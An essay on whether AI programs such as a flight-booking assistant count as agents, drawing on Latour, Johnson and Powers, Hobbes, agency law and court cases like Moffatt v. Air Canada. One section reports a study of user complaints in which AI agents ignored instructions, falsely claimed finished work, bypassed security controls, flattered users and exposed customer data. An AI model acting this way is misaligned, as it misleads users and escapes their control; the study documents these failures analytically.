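Callon and Latour answered that their approach was the only way out of a quandary their critics had created for themselves. They may be right about how to do sociology, but we can't discover that people and things are alike by using a method that treats them alike from the start. Latour says in a note that he doesn't try to assign some abilities permanently to humans and others to nonhumans, because he wants to follow how abilities are distributed in each case. That is a sensible rule for an investigator, and it leaves open what he will find.

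### Actions that machines can mimic

In *The Shape of Actions*, Collins and Kusch (1998) offer a way to explain how a spring can replace a porter without acting. They distinguish two kinds of intentional human action. Members of a community expect polimorphic actions, such as writing a love letter, to vary with the social context. Mimeomorphic actions, such as swinging a golf club, do not vary in that way. In their view, machines cannot act but can mimic mimeomorphic actions, because people do much the same thing each time they perform one.

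Like a golf swing, shutting a door after each visitor is nearly the same action each time. A good porter also adapts to the visitor. He holds the door for a grandmother, keeps it open for removal men, and perhaps closes it a little sooner on someone he dislikes. The door-closer replaces only the uniform part of his job, and the people Latour lists as struggling with the door are those who needed the rest. So when we hear that a machine does a person's job, it is worth asking how much of the job it does.

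People often make up for what machines fail to do. DevelopSense, a site about software testing, discusses what Collins and Kusch call "repair", by which people fix up their interactions with each other and with machines. Latour describes several cases without using the word. Staff at La Halle aux Cuirs timed their steps to suit the slamming door, and office workers stick labels on photocopiers telling colleagues to call the secretary instead of adding toner themselves. The notice about the strike was also a request for repair, this time for visitors to do what the spring no longer did. Ana may likewise correct a misspelt name before her program sends the booking, and if she does this without thinking, she will credit the program with work that was partly hers.

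The distinction is harder to apply to Ana's program than to a spring. Language models can write love letters, and will write differently to a shy correspondent than to a bold one, so uniformity can't explain why this behaviour is easy to mimic. Collins and Kusch could reply that the program still isn't courting anyone, because it has no love to declare. That is a plausible reason to deny that it performs the action, but it depends on whether the program feels love, not on whether its letters vary.

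### Verbeek's middle position

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek accepts that artifacts do more than carry out their users' wishes, but does not conclude that they are agents by themselves. He calls what they do "mediation". In *Materializing Morality*, he argues that technologies help shape human actions and so give "material answers to the ethical question of how to act". Engineers are therefore doing "ethics by other means", whether they intend to or not.

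Verbeek treats Latour's prescriptions as only one aspect of mediation. An antenatal test, for instance, can confront expectant parents with a decision about abortion that they would not otherwise have had to make, even though it doesn't push anybody through a door or sound an alarm until they obey. Similarly, if Ana's program lists only flights, in order of price, she may never consider the train.

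Mediation explains how artifacts can have effects that nobody intended, which the older picture of neutral tools leaves out. The person who installed the hydraulic piston probably didn't mean to exclude grandmothers, yet the door excluded Latour's. Because of such unintended effects, Verbeek, in *Morality in Design*, thinks it plausible to ascribe some morality to artifacts themselves, and not only to their designers.

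Many philosophers would refuse to call an artifact itself moral. Kroes and Verbeek describe a traditional view on which only agents and their acts can be morally good or bad. On that view, it is a mistake to call a speed bump good, bad or even neutral. They also ask whether influencing people is enough to make a thing moral. It seems not to be, since the weather influences people too. An artifact differs from the weather because somebody designed it and somebody can usually change it. Once the historians learned that a grandmother could not open their door, they could fit a lighter piston, and if they didn't bother, they would be to blame, not the piston.

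F. Allan Hanson, a contributor to the same volume, discusses a theory that the doer of an action is the whole combination of people and things needed to carry it out. On this theory, Ana and her program would have booked the flight together. This fits the case quite well, because neither of them booked it alone. But the combination would also have to include the airline's computers and the cable that connects them, and being part of a doer does not make the cable an agent.

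## The comparison with lawyers, brokers and other human surrogates

Ana could have asked Marta, a travel agent, to book her flight. Marta would have kept to Ana's dates and budget, and nobody would doubt that she was acting. *Computers as Surrogate Agents* (Johnson and Powers, 2009) uses people in jobs like hers as a model for computers. A surrogate agent looks after the interests of a particular client, whereas Latour's porter minds a door for whoever comes through it.

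Stockbrokers, lawyers and performers' managers pursue other people's desires at work. Their conduct falls under role morality, the obligations that come with a position, and their personal interest is in fulfilling the role. Johnson and Powers think philosophers tend instead to picture an agent as someone who pursues her own desires, with morality limiting what she may do to others. Debates about whether computers could be moral agents usually focus on whether they could have intelligence, rationality or consciousness like ours. If computers can have a surrogate's kind of agency, they might have it without being persons or conscious.

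In a conference abstract with the same title, Johnson and Powers draw four parallels:

1. Authorisation: a client hires a surrogate to do a range of things, and a user puts a program into operation.
2. Direction: both work towards an outcome that the client or user wants.
3. Information: the client or user tells both of them what they need to know.
4. Constraints: the client or user expects both of them to stay within certain limits.

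All four parallels hold for Ana's program, but they mostly describe what Ana does. She authorises the booking, wants the flight, supplies the dates and sets the limit. She would do the same with Marta, so the parallels show that a client relates to both delegates in much the same way. To find out whether the delegates themselves are alike, we have to look at their side of the arrangement.

### Marta and the program compared

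Marta becomes Ana's agent only when she agrees to do what Ana asks on the phone. She might turn the job down because she is going on holiday, or take it and later give it up, whereas the program starts when Ana presses a key. Accepting, refusing and resigning all involve considering a job and making a decision, so Marta has to be able to act before she can become anybody's surrogate. This difference matters for agency, although the legal right to refuse does not. Aristotle's enslaved weaver was just as much an agent even though she had no right to refuse her owner or leave him.

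A language model, too, may decline a request, such as one for help travelling on a forged passport. Whether that counts as refusing depends on what goes on inside the model, since a vending machine also rejects foreign coins.

Marta has interests of her own. She would like to go home at five, and one airline may pay her more commission than another. When she ignores the commission and books the cheaper seat, she is being loyal to Ana. If the program has no interests, it has nothing to set aside, so it can't be loyal in this way. This difference matters more for role morality than for agency, because a travel agent who cared about nothing except her clients' holidays would be odd but would still be acting. The company that sells the program does have interests, and if it built the program to favour an airline that paid it, Ana could get a worse deal even if the program wanted nothing.

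Johnson and Powers point out that a surrogate needs accurate information to do her job properly, and that human surrogates are often responsible for gathering it and keeping it current. Marta, for example, should ask whether Ana's passport is still valid. To Johnson and Powers, the adequacy of a computer's information seemed to depend on the program and the user. This difference between human and computer surrogates has narrowed, because a program like Ana's can look up a country's entry rules and prompt her for the expiry date. The ability to find things out bears on agency, which is a separate question from who is liable when nobody checks the passport.

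Ana's bank could enforce her limit of 300 pounds by blocking any larger payment, so the program could not overspend. Or the limit could be just a sentence in her request, which the program has to interpret and might ignore. Marta's limit is of this second kind. If a delegate could break a limit but reliably keeps to it, that is some evidence that the limit guides what it does, though a thermostat would also pass this test.

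Ana can sue Marta for carelessness or for exceeding her authority, but she cannot sue the program. This difference concerns only liability, since a law allowing lawsuits against insured programs would not change how Ana's program runs. Johnson and Powers conclude that people should develop standards of diligence and authority for computer agents, perhaps before putting them into operation, which is good advice whether or not computers are agents.

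### Proxies and seals

A surrogate's act can count as her client's. *Proxy Agency* (Ludwig 2017) explains how, starting with a spokesperson. A group appoints her and gives her a message, and the audience knows about the arrangement. When she reads the message out, the group, rather than the spokesperson, makes the announcement.

Ludwig relies on the idea of a status function, which a thing can serve only because the people dealing with it accept that it does. Banknotes, royal seals and spokespeople all have status functions, but a spokesperson accepts her role and can fulfil it only by exercising her own agency. A prisoner of war's role is different because his captors assign it and enforce its rules without needing his agreement.

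One of Ludwig's examples resembles Ana's case. Suppose he gives someone power of attorney over his investments and lets her use her own judgement. When she buys shares in his name, he counts as having bought them. He is intentionally handling his investments through her, but he has not intentionally bought those particular shares. Similarly, Ana intentionally had a flight booked, and so bought a seat through Zurich, but she did not intentionally choose Zurich. The booking can be hers even though nobody was directing the program at three in the morning.

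This does not make the program a proxy. On Ludwig's account, a proxy is an agent who accepts a role, so she must already have agency, whereas a seal needs none. If the airline treats the program's messages as Ana's commitments, Ana has bought the ticket even if the program is working only as a very elaborate seal. We can't tell from the purchase alone whether the program is more like a seal or more like Marta.

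A person can act for someone without being their proxy. A court-appointed guardian who manages a child's assets acts for the child, but the child has not authorised her. Ludwig notes that we don't describe the child as buying and selling. Authorisation therefore explains whose purchase it is, but the guardian has her own agency whether or not the child has authorised her.

### Johnson's missing condition

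Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), argues that computers are "moral entities but not moral agents". She takes the standard account of moral action to have five conditions:

1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving her body.
3. The internal states cause the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
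5. The effect is on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers can meet all of these except the first. Ana's program sends messages because of its internal states, money leaves her account, and she ends up better or worse off. But Johnson denies that computers have mental states. Even if we could interpret some of their states as mental, she adds, they would still lack intendings to act, which come from freedom. She imagines that John and Jack both believe Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want her to stop, and see a gun at hand. Only John shoots. Since their beliefs and desires are the same, Johnson says the difference is that John has formed an intending to act. She admits this freedom is "somewhat mysterious".

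Some computer systems may not be deterministic either, which could suggest that they too have freedom. Johnson replies that we have no way of knowing whether their indeterminism is like ours in the way that matters for morality. That is a reason to suspend judgement, and it doesn't support her stronger conclusion that computers can never be independent moral agents. Even if she is right, her conclusion covers only moral agency. She traces her notion of freedom to a Cartesian tradition that also denied it to animals, yet a cat still acts when it stalks a bird.

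Johnson does not think computers are morally neutral. A designer makes an artifact respond to certain inputs in certain ways, which gives it a kind of intentionality, close to what other philosophers call derived intentionality. Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Nobody is operating it, but its designers made it explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to put it. She says the same of a program that searches for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm, and learns better methods. Designer, artifact and user "acted as one", and if the people involved cannot foresee what the program will do, they are responsible for taking that risk. On this view, Ana, the engineers and the program all had a part in the overnight booking.

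Johnson's account of joint action is hard to reconcile with the surrogate model. Johnson calls an artifact that people act with "effectively a prosthetic", but Marta is not Ana's prosthetic. If Marta lies to the airline to get a discount, she has done wrong herself, whatever Ana asked for. The surrogate model was attractive because a broker or lawyer is a separate agent from her client, but on Johnson's account the computer is not separate from its user.

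Johnson leaves room for a reconciliation. She mentions a weaker sense of "agent" and refers readers to the surrogate paper. In this sense, an agent is a person or machine that performs a task for someone and whose behaviour has moral consequences. Ana's program can then be a surrogate without being a moral agent in the full sense. But a signature stamp could also qualify if using it had moral consequences, and the comparison with lawyers seemed to imply something stronger.

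### From a model to a metaphor

Johnson later became more cautious about the comparison. In the volume that Kroes and Verbeek edited, she and Merel Noorman (2014) distinguish three conceptions of agency that people apply to artifacts. The first is causal efficacy, which a thermostat has when it controls the temperature of a refrigerator. The second is acting for someone, which means performing a task on their behalf. The third is autonomy, which in the moral sense means being able to think, decide and act for reasons. Johnson and Noorman regard talk of artifacts "acting for" people as a metaphor, and they say the surrogate paper used one. They think tax software resembles an accountant in some respects but differs in important ways.

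Johnson and Noorman argue that people delegate both tasks and responsibility to human surrogates, but only tasks to artifacts. A writer who hires a literary agent cannot specify every move in a negotiation, so she gives the agent latitude and expects an explanation of the agent's decisions. People define an artifact's task by rules and tolerate variation only where they don't care about it. For example, they don't mind if a clock's hands are a few milliseconds off. If the hands run backwards, they consider the clock broken but don't hold it responsible.

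This describes clocks better than it describes recent software. As Chai and Railton observe, driverless taxis could never serve the public if passengers had to specify every action. People give such a system a goal and some constraints, and it works out the means. Ana leaves the choice to her program, and she cares a great deal which flight it picks. So her program has some of the latitude that a literary agent has, although no one holds it responsible for the result.

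Johnson and Noorman also have a practical reason for keeping responsibility with people. Designers who expect to answer for their machines will behave differently from those who don't. That is a good reason to hold the engineers accountable, but it would be just as good if the program had agency of its own. A hospital can be responsible for its surgeons' mistakes even though the surgeons are agents themselves.

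The third conception, autonomy, has two senses. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works without immediate human control, while moral philosophers use the word for the capacity to choose freely, which Johnson and Noorman reserve for human beings. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, accepts causal efficacy and "acting for" as uncontroversial, but objects to autonomy in both senses.

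Tollon argues against the engineering sense using Richard Alterman's point that developers prepare a system, run it, find a bug and take it back for repair. Because the system keeps moving between these stages, Tollon thinks we should not call it autonomous at the level of design. This argument is not very persuasive. Marta may go on a training course after botching a booking, but she still made the booking without supervision. Tollon himself describes a military drone as acting autonomously from take-off.

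Tollon's objection to the moral sense is stronger. Johnson assumes that people have free choice and that free choice is incompatible with determinism. Many philosophers reject that position and still hold lawyers responsible for what they do. Tollon mentions less demanding accounts, in which autonomy might be the ability to govern oneself or to act according to one's aims. He does not develop any of them, so his argument removes a reason for excluding programs but does not show that they qualify as autonomous.

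Tollon also tries to separate autonomy from responsibility. He imagines that the drone kills civilians because somebody programmed the wrong location into it. He says the drone was autonomous but a human was at fault. The example proves less than he wants, since we might also excuse a human pilot who had the same wrong coordinates. A drone that chose the wrong target itself would be a better test. That case would also involve adaptability, which, as Tollon notes, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders treat as separate from autonomy.

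### Agents that people use as instruments

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, argues that many current AI systems are both instruments and agents. He assumes functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their causal roles. On this theory, a system is an agent if it has states that represent its surroundings and states that specify how things should be, and can intervene when the two don't match. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero qualifies because it represents the board, aims to win and chooses moves accordingly, and Ana's program would qualify too.

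Köhler calls systems like these minimal agents, a category that also includes animals and children, and distinguishes them from moral agents, who can be responsible for what they do. He assumes that current AI systems are minimal agents and asks who is responsible when one of them causes harm. According to Köhler, Nyholm (2017) holds that automated cars and military robots have supervised agency, meaning that they act together with the people who oversee them. Nyholm compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is in charge and is responsible.

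Köhler agrees that the agency is supervised, but denies that it amounts to acting together. He tests the idea with Michael Bratman's account of shared intention, which he thinks gives Nyholm the best chance. For Ana and her program to book the flight together in Bratman's sense, each must intend that *they* book it and fit its plans to the other's, and both must know all this. But the program can do its job just by looking for a suitable flight, while Ana intends to use it to get one. Köhler makes the same point about a self-driving car, which needs to reach the destination but need not intend that it and the passenger drive there together.

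Köhler concludes that people use such systems as they use horses for travel or dogs for finding drugs. The animal's agency does not excuse its owner. A trainer must prepare a dog properly and warn buyers of the risks, and a police officer must not set it on bystanders. Köhler thinks similar rules apply to those who make and use AI, with stricter ones for designers, who have more control over a system's behavior than a trainer has over a dog's.

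If Köhler is right, Ana's program is more like a drug dog than a royal seal. The dog really does search for drugs, but it has not accepted a role in Ludwig's sense and has no authority to sign a contract for the police. A seal can commit a king to a treaty without doing anything of its own. Ana's program can commit her to a purchase and, on Köhler's account, also acts, but unlike Marta, it doesn't have to agree to work for her first. A critic can reject Köhler's conclusion by arguing that the program's internal states are not real beliefs or goals, but not by pointing out whom the program serves.

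### How current programs measure up

People already judge software by some of the standards they apply to human surrogates. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. It excludes cases where the agent lacked the ability, much as one might distinguish a travel agent who can't find a cheap flight from one who ignores the budget.

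Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. The researchers drew up a list of 23 types of failure, and a language model used it to find and label 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. The agent violated explicit instructions in 13.0% of the failures and gave a false account of what it had done in another 10.3%. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so. Another wanted advice on some content, but the agent began rewriting it.

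A good surrogate knows when to consult the client. AI agents took consequential steps without asking in 4.2% of the reported failures, and asked unnecessarily in 1.2%. One user complained that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot did not stop to ask, whereas a human colleague "would pause and ask".

These are shares of complaints, so they don't tell us how often agents fail. The communities were also mostly interested in coding, and people tend to post about unusual or frustrating experiences. To find out how common the failures were, the researchers described them to 73 experienced users. Each user judged five types, which meant that only 14 to 17 people judged each one. The results bore little relation to the Reddit counts:

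| Type of failure | Share of failures on Reddit | Users who had experienced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving way to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Unwarranted confidence | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing security controls | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Appearing to succeed while missing the point | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
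| Exposing information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

The most common failure in the table is giving way to the user, which Ana might mistake for good service. If she insists that a 40-minute connection is plenty, Marta should tell her when it isn't. A program that gives way follows Ana's wishes at the expense of her interests, and Johnson and Powers's model tends not to distinguish the two. The rarest failure was exposing information, the danger Johnson and Powers had asked about, though users may not notice it when it happens. In one Reddit report, an agent disclosed customers' names and reservation times.

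Agents seem to be getting better at following orders. Failures such as ignoring instructions and departing from an agreed plan fell from 31.4% of reports to 20.7% over the period. Reports of agents wasting resources or stopping at the wrong time rose, perhaps because users were giving them larger tasks. People who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate again than those who had only imagined one.

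When something went wrong, users typically rewrote their instructions, changed the agent's permissions or checked its work themselves. An employer might do the same with a careless assistant, but could also ask the assistant for an explanation, as a writer can ask a literary agent. An AI agent will usually give an explanation too, but false reports of its own actions are among the failures people complain about most, so Ana would do better to check the booking with the airline.

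## Representation and the law of agency

The airline treats Ana as the buyer of the ticket through Zurich, although she was asleep when the program paid for it. Thomas Hobbes explained in *Leviathan* (1651) how one party's actions can count as another's. Lawyers have their own explanation, parts of which come from Roman law.

### Hobbes on authors and actors

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, "Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated" (Standard Ebooks edition), Hobbes defines a person as someone whose words or actions people consider either as his own or as representing those of someone or something else. In the first case he is a natural person, and in the second an artificial one. "Artificial" here means acting as a representative, not being manufactured. For example, a barrister is an artificial person while she speaks for her client and a natural person when she speaks for herself.

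*Persona* was the Latin word for an actor's disguise, especially a mask, and people later used it for anyone who represents another, in court as well as on stage. Hobbes quotes Cicero's remark that he bore three persons: his own, his adversary's and the judge's. Cicero was still one man, since being a person in this sense is like having a part in a play, which doesn't change the nature of whoever takes it.

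When the represented party owns what the representative says and does, Hobbes calls the representative the actor and the represented party the author. He explains authority by comparing it with property. An author has a right to do certain things, just as an owner has a right to possess his goods, and an actor works by licence from whoever has the right to do the action.

Suppose Ana authorises Marta, a travel agent, to spend up to 300 pounds. If Marta accepts a fare of 280, Ana owes the money just as if she had accepted it herself. If Marta accepts a fare of 400, Ana owes nothing, and the airline bears the risk of having dealt with Marta without knowing the limits of her authority. If Marta invented Ana, Marta must pay, because she is the only author of the purchase.

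Hobbes also holds that when an author orders something against the law of nature, and the actor has already promised to obey, only the author breaks that law. A clerk who had promised to obey her employer could then forge a will on his orders and be blameless. Few people would accept this today. But even if Hobbes were right, the clerk would still be the one who forged the will, so owning an action is different from performing it.

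### Whether a thing can be an actor

Hobbes thinks almost anything can have a representative. A rector can represent a church, a master a hospital and an overseer a bridge. Inanimate things can't be authors, that is, they can't authorise anybody, so their representatives get their authority from the things' owners or governors. Hobbes says this is possible only where there is already a civil government. He says much the same of the heathen gods, who held property through officers of the state even though "an idol is nothing".

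In these cases a person represents a thing. Hobbes's chapter doesn't discuss the reverse arrangement, in which a thing such as Ana's program represents a person. Ana can certainly be an author, since she can reason and has a right to spend her own money. It is less clear that the program can be an actor. The representatives Hobbes lists, such as attorneys, deputies and lieutenants, are all people. Some of his rules also require an actor who can have obligations. If a thief runs the program with Ana's stolen card, the authority is feigned, and Hobbes says the actor must then keep the bargain. The program can't owe anyone a fare, so the airline would pursue the thief.

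On a strict reading, then, the program is not an actor. Ana buys the ticket as a natural person by an unusual method, much as she might buy it by posting a letter. On a looser reading, the program could be an actor, because Hobbes's definition depends on how people consider words and actions, "whether truly or by fiction". If a fiction lets a bridge have a representative, another could let a program be a representative. The looser reading works well enough for the rule Ana and the airline care about, that she must pay for what she authorised.

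Hobbes's account doesn't support the view that the program takes on something of Ana by representing her. A bridge represented by an overseer is still a bridge, and it would be odd if representing someone changed a thing more than being represented does. Hobbes also separates authorship from human nature. He says that children and "madmen" can't be authors while they lack the use of reason, but he doesn't suggest that they aren't human.

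Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, cite Hobbes in support of the principle that if Ana may use a website herself, she should ordinarily be allowed to use it through an AI agent. Their reason is that a delegate who exercises Ana's entitlement doesn't need a separate one. They describe such agents as able to weigh trade-offs and exercise judgement, but also compare them to a browser the user has chosen. The principle doesn't depend on which description is better, because the entitlement is Ana's either way.

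Pattison and colleagues also consider the objection that if a site may forbid customers to share their accounts with other people, it may also forbid sharing them with programs. They answer that a human stand-in might get a benefit she would otherwise have paid for, while an AI agent gets nothing for itself and would never have been a customer. This answer overlooks the company that supplies the agent, which may benefit a good deal. But if the answer works, the program may stand in for Ana more freely than a friend could because it is *unlike* a person.

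### Standing for someone and acting for someone

Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that Hobbes had explained only part of what representation means. On his account, a representative who stays within her authority represents her client, however badly she serves him. Yet people often complain that a politician with a valid mandate does not represent them.

Pitkin distinguished standing for someone from acting for someone. A flag stands for a country as a symbol, and a portrait stands for its sitter by resembling him. A parliament may stand for the voters in a similar way if it has the same proportion of farmers as they do. Acting for someone means pursuing that person's interests while remaining responsive to them, and Pitkin thought it required the representative to use independent judgement. The person represented must be capable of judgement too, so that the two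 could disagree.

Given this distinction, the fact that an artifact acts for Ana does not show that it is like her. Likeness matters to some kinds of representation. A portrait that looks nothing like its sitter is usually a failure, but a barrister can act for a client who differs from her in age, sex, language and temperament.

A signature stamp can stand for a manager, but it can't act for her in Pitkin's sense. Ana's program does more than the stamp, because it compares flights and rejects some of them. Whether it acts for Ana in Pitkin's sense depends on whether it uses judgement to do this. Suppose the only flight that would get Ana to her sister's wedding on time costs 310 pounds. A good representative would notice that her budget now conflicts with the purpose of her trip, and would ask her about it. If the program did the same, that would be some evidence of judgement, which Ana's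 authorisation alone couldn't provide.

### What makes someone an agent in law

American lawyers often use the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. The *Restatement* summarizes the common law, and judges can follow it, but it isn't a statute. As Riedl and Desai quote it, agency is a fiduciary relationship that arises when one person, the principal, "manifests assent" to another, the agent, that the agent shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent agrees. "Fiduciary" means that the agent must put the principal's interests first. The definition therefore requires two persons who both assent.

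A program might satisfy part of this more easily than one would expect. To manifest assent is to give an outward sign of it, and a language model can reply "Certainly, I'll book that for you". The reply doesn't settle whether anything inside the program amounts to agreeing, but that question doesn't arise, because the program isn't a person in the required sense.

The *Restatement* defines a person as an individual or other entity with the legal capacity to have rights and obligations. The official comment on this definition, quoted in Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026), states that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". According to the comment, the user of a program that malfunctions is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty instrument. The comment describes the position "at present", which leaves room for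 the law to change.

So Ana's program is not her agent in this legal sense. The program's legal status is good evidence about who will have to pay, but weak evidence about whether it has agency of its own, because a legislature could make such programs legal persons without changing how the programs compare flights.

The legal rules can still help us judge what an artifact did. Riedl and Desai describe implied authority, which covers what an agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. In their example, you tell someone to spend up to $100 to have a document delivered by 10 a.m. If she chooses a $95 courier over the $75 post because the post has been unreliable lately, she has probably stayed within her authority. If she spends $150 without authority, she owes you $50.

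Ana never mentioned layovers, but a travel agent would reasonably understand that she didn't want to spend nine hours at an airport, so Marta would have implied authority to reject the cheaper flight. If the program's authority also depends on what it understands, we first have to show that it understands something. A court could avoid this difficulty by asking what Ana and the airline could reasonably have expected from the program, which it could answer even if the program understands nothing. The remedy is harder to adapt, because a program that overspends by 50 pounds has no money to repay her.

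### The fiction that two people are one

According to a Latin legal maxim, *qui facit per alium facit per se*, whoever acts through another acts himself. An early version, in a collection of church law that Pope Boniface VIII issued in 1298, states only that acting through another is *as if* one acted oneself. That wording attributes the act to the person represented without implying that only one party acted.

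Without the "as if", the maxim can suggest that a principal and an agent are one person. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, criticised this fiction in *Agency*, which the *Harvard Law Review* published in 1891. He traced it to the Roman household, whose head answered for his children and slaves, and argued that lawyers had kept applying it to free servants. Holmes thought the modern law of agency resulted from a conflict between the logic of applying the fiction consistently and the good sense of stopping when the results became too unjust.

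Holmes didn't think we need the fiction that a principal and his agent are one person to explain why someone is responsible for what he knowingly orders. If Ana orders a ticket, the ordinary reasons for making buyers pay are enough. Lawyers are tempted to use the fiction when they want to make someone pay for what he did not order. Suppose an employer tells his driver to go slowly, but the driver speeds and hurts somebody. The employer may have to pay, even though he was careful. There may be good reasons for this, such as that he profits from the driving and can insure against accidents, but the fiction isn't one of them.

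The legal fiction that an agent and her principal are one person doesn't show that a program acting for Ana shares her human nature. If Ana and the program were literally one, the program would be human, but it would also share her birthday and be allowed to vote in her place. Even with human agents, lawyers apply the fiction only where it is useful. Marta, as Ana's agent, can sue Ana for her fee, which she couldn't do if they were the same person.

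Roman law is a better comparison, because the Romans used people without legal personality to do business. A slave could not own property or sue anyone, and whatever he acquired belonged to his master. At first he couldn't put his master in debt. The jurist Gaius wrote that slaves can make our position better but not worse. This rule suited masters until they wanted slaves to run their businesses, since merchants would be reluctant to give credit to a slave whose master could refuse to pay.

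The Roman praetors, the magistrates in charge of the courts, allowed merchants to sue a master over his slave's debts. If the master had ordered the transaction, or had put the slave in charge of a shop or ship, he could be liable for the whole debt. If he had only let the slave manage a fund, called a *peculium*, he was normally liable up to its value. A master could also post a notice warning customers not to deal with the slave who kept his shop. The jurist Ulpian said the notice had to be in clear letters in front of the shop, where people could read it from the ground.

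Some modern writers, including the legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo, have suggested a similar fund for robots. A prepaid card with 300 pounds on it would serve much the same purpose for Ana, capping her losses and letting the airline know that money was available to cover the program's commitments.

But the slave could already haggle and judge which customers would pay, independently of the praetors' rules, and his master put him in charge of the shop because of those abilities. Like Aristotle's enslaved weaver, he was an agent and a human being whatever others called him, so the *Restatement*'s word "instrumentalities" doesn't prove that software lacks agency. The program's power to bind Ana isn't proof of agency either, since a seal can also bind its owner.

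### The chatbot, the hiring software and the shopping assistant

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But the airline gave no bereavement refunds after travel, according to a page the chatbot linked to. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied, and the airline refused. He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

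In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts or tribunals.

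Riedl and Desai say that the chatbot "authorized" a lower fare, but Rivers decided the case on the ground that the airline had been careless in giving Moffatt false information, so he didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. Air Canada's argument would have been just as bad if a human clerk had typed the same answer, because an employer can't normally escape liability for a clerk's careless advice by pointing out that the clerk is somebody else. We can therefore learn very little from the ruling about what sort of thing the chatbot was.

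In *Mobley v. Workday*, the software's part in the decision mattered more. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's screening software and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. American employment discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, but Workday argued that it only supplied a tool.

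In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, allowed Mobley to pursue the claim that Workday was an agent of the employers. She reasoned that, if his allegations were true, the employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates, and its software was not merely applying their criteria by rote. She dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether anyone had suffered discrimination.

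The agent in Lin's ruling is Workday the company, not its software. But the more the software decided, the stronger the argument that employers had delegated hiring to Workday. Her reasoning depends on the job the software did and does not require the software to have understood what a job applicant is.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the closest of the three to Ana's case. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store, and Perplexity declined to let Amazon identify the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March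 2026 the trial court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated an order restricting an AI assistant's access to Amazon. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges' view that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the user, not the assistant, accessed Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation of the Act could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for shopping with an AI assistant.

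The court decided only what "access" means in that Act and a similar Californian one, on the facts before it. It did not decide that a program may do whatever its user may do. The result might differ for a program that contacted Amazon directly from its maker's servers. The judges also left Amazon free to restrict its customers through its terms of service.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). A software trade association supported the request, complaining that the ruling left great uncertainty about when a company is responsible for what its AI agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then changed its approach. Constantin reported on 21 September that it had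 filed an amended complaint and blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store, relying mainly on contract law for both moves (*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Ana might thus be free to shop at a store herself and still break her contract with it by sending a program to shop for her.

Wu thinks the Ninth Circuit's reasoning depends too much on which computer the software runs on. He says Perplexity could be seen as an extension of the user, like the maker of any other browser, or as a friend she sends to the shop, who also needs the shop's permission. He would decide by asking whom the software was acting for. The company should presumptively inherit the user's permission if the software was buying what she asked for, but lose that protection if it used her account to collect data for the company's own projects.

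Wu's test is better than one based on a server's location, because Ana doesn't know or care where the instructions come from. But the "friend" in his test is still Perplexity, not the assistant. The Act also requires intention. Wu, citing the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, looks for it in a human being because present AI systems don't have intentions as humans do, but that claim needs its own evidence.

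Courts sometimes have to decide who performed an act even when nobody thinks the machine involved did it. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, recalls a dispute over Cablevision's remote video recording service. The court had to decide whether the company or its customers made the copies, and it chose the customers because they had pressed the button.

### Corporations and ambassadors

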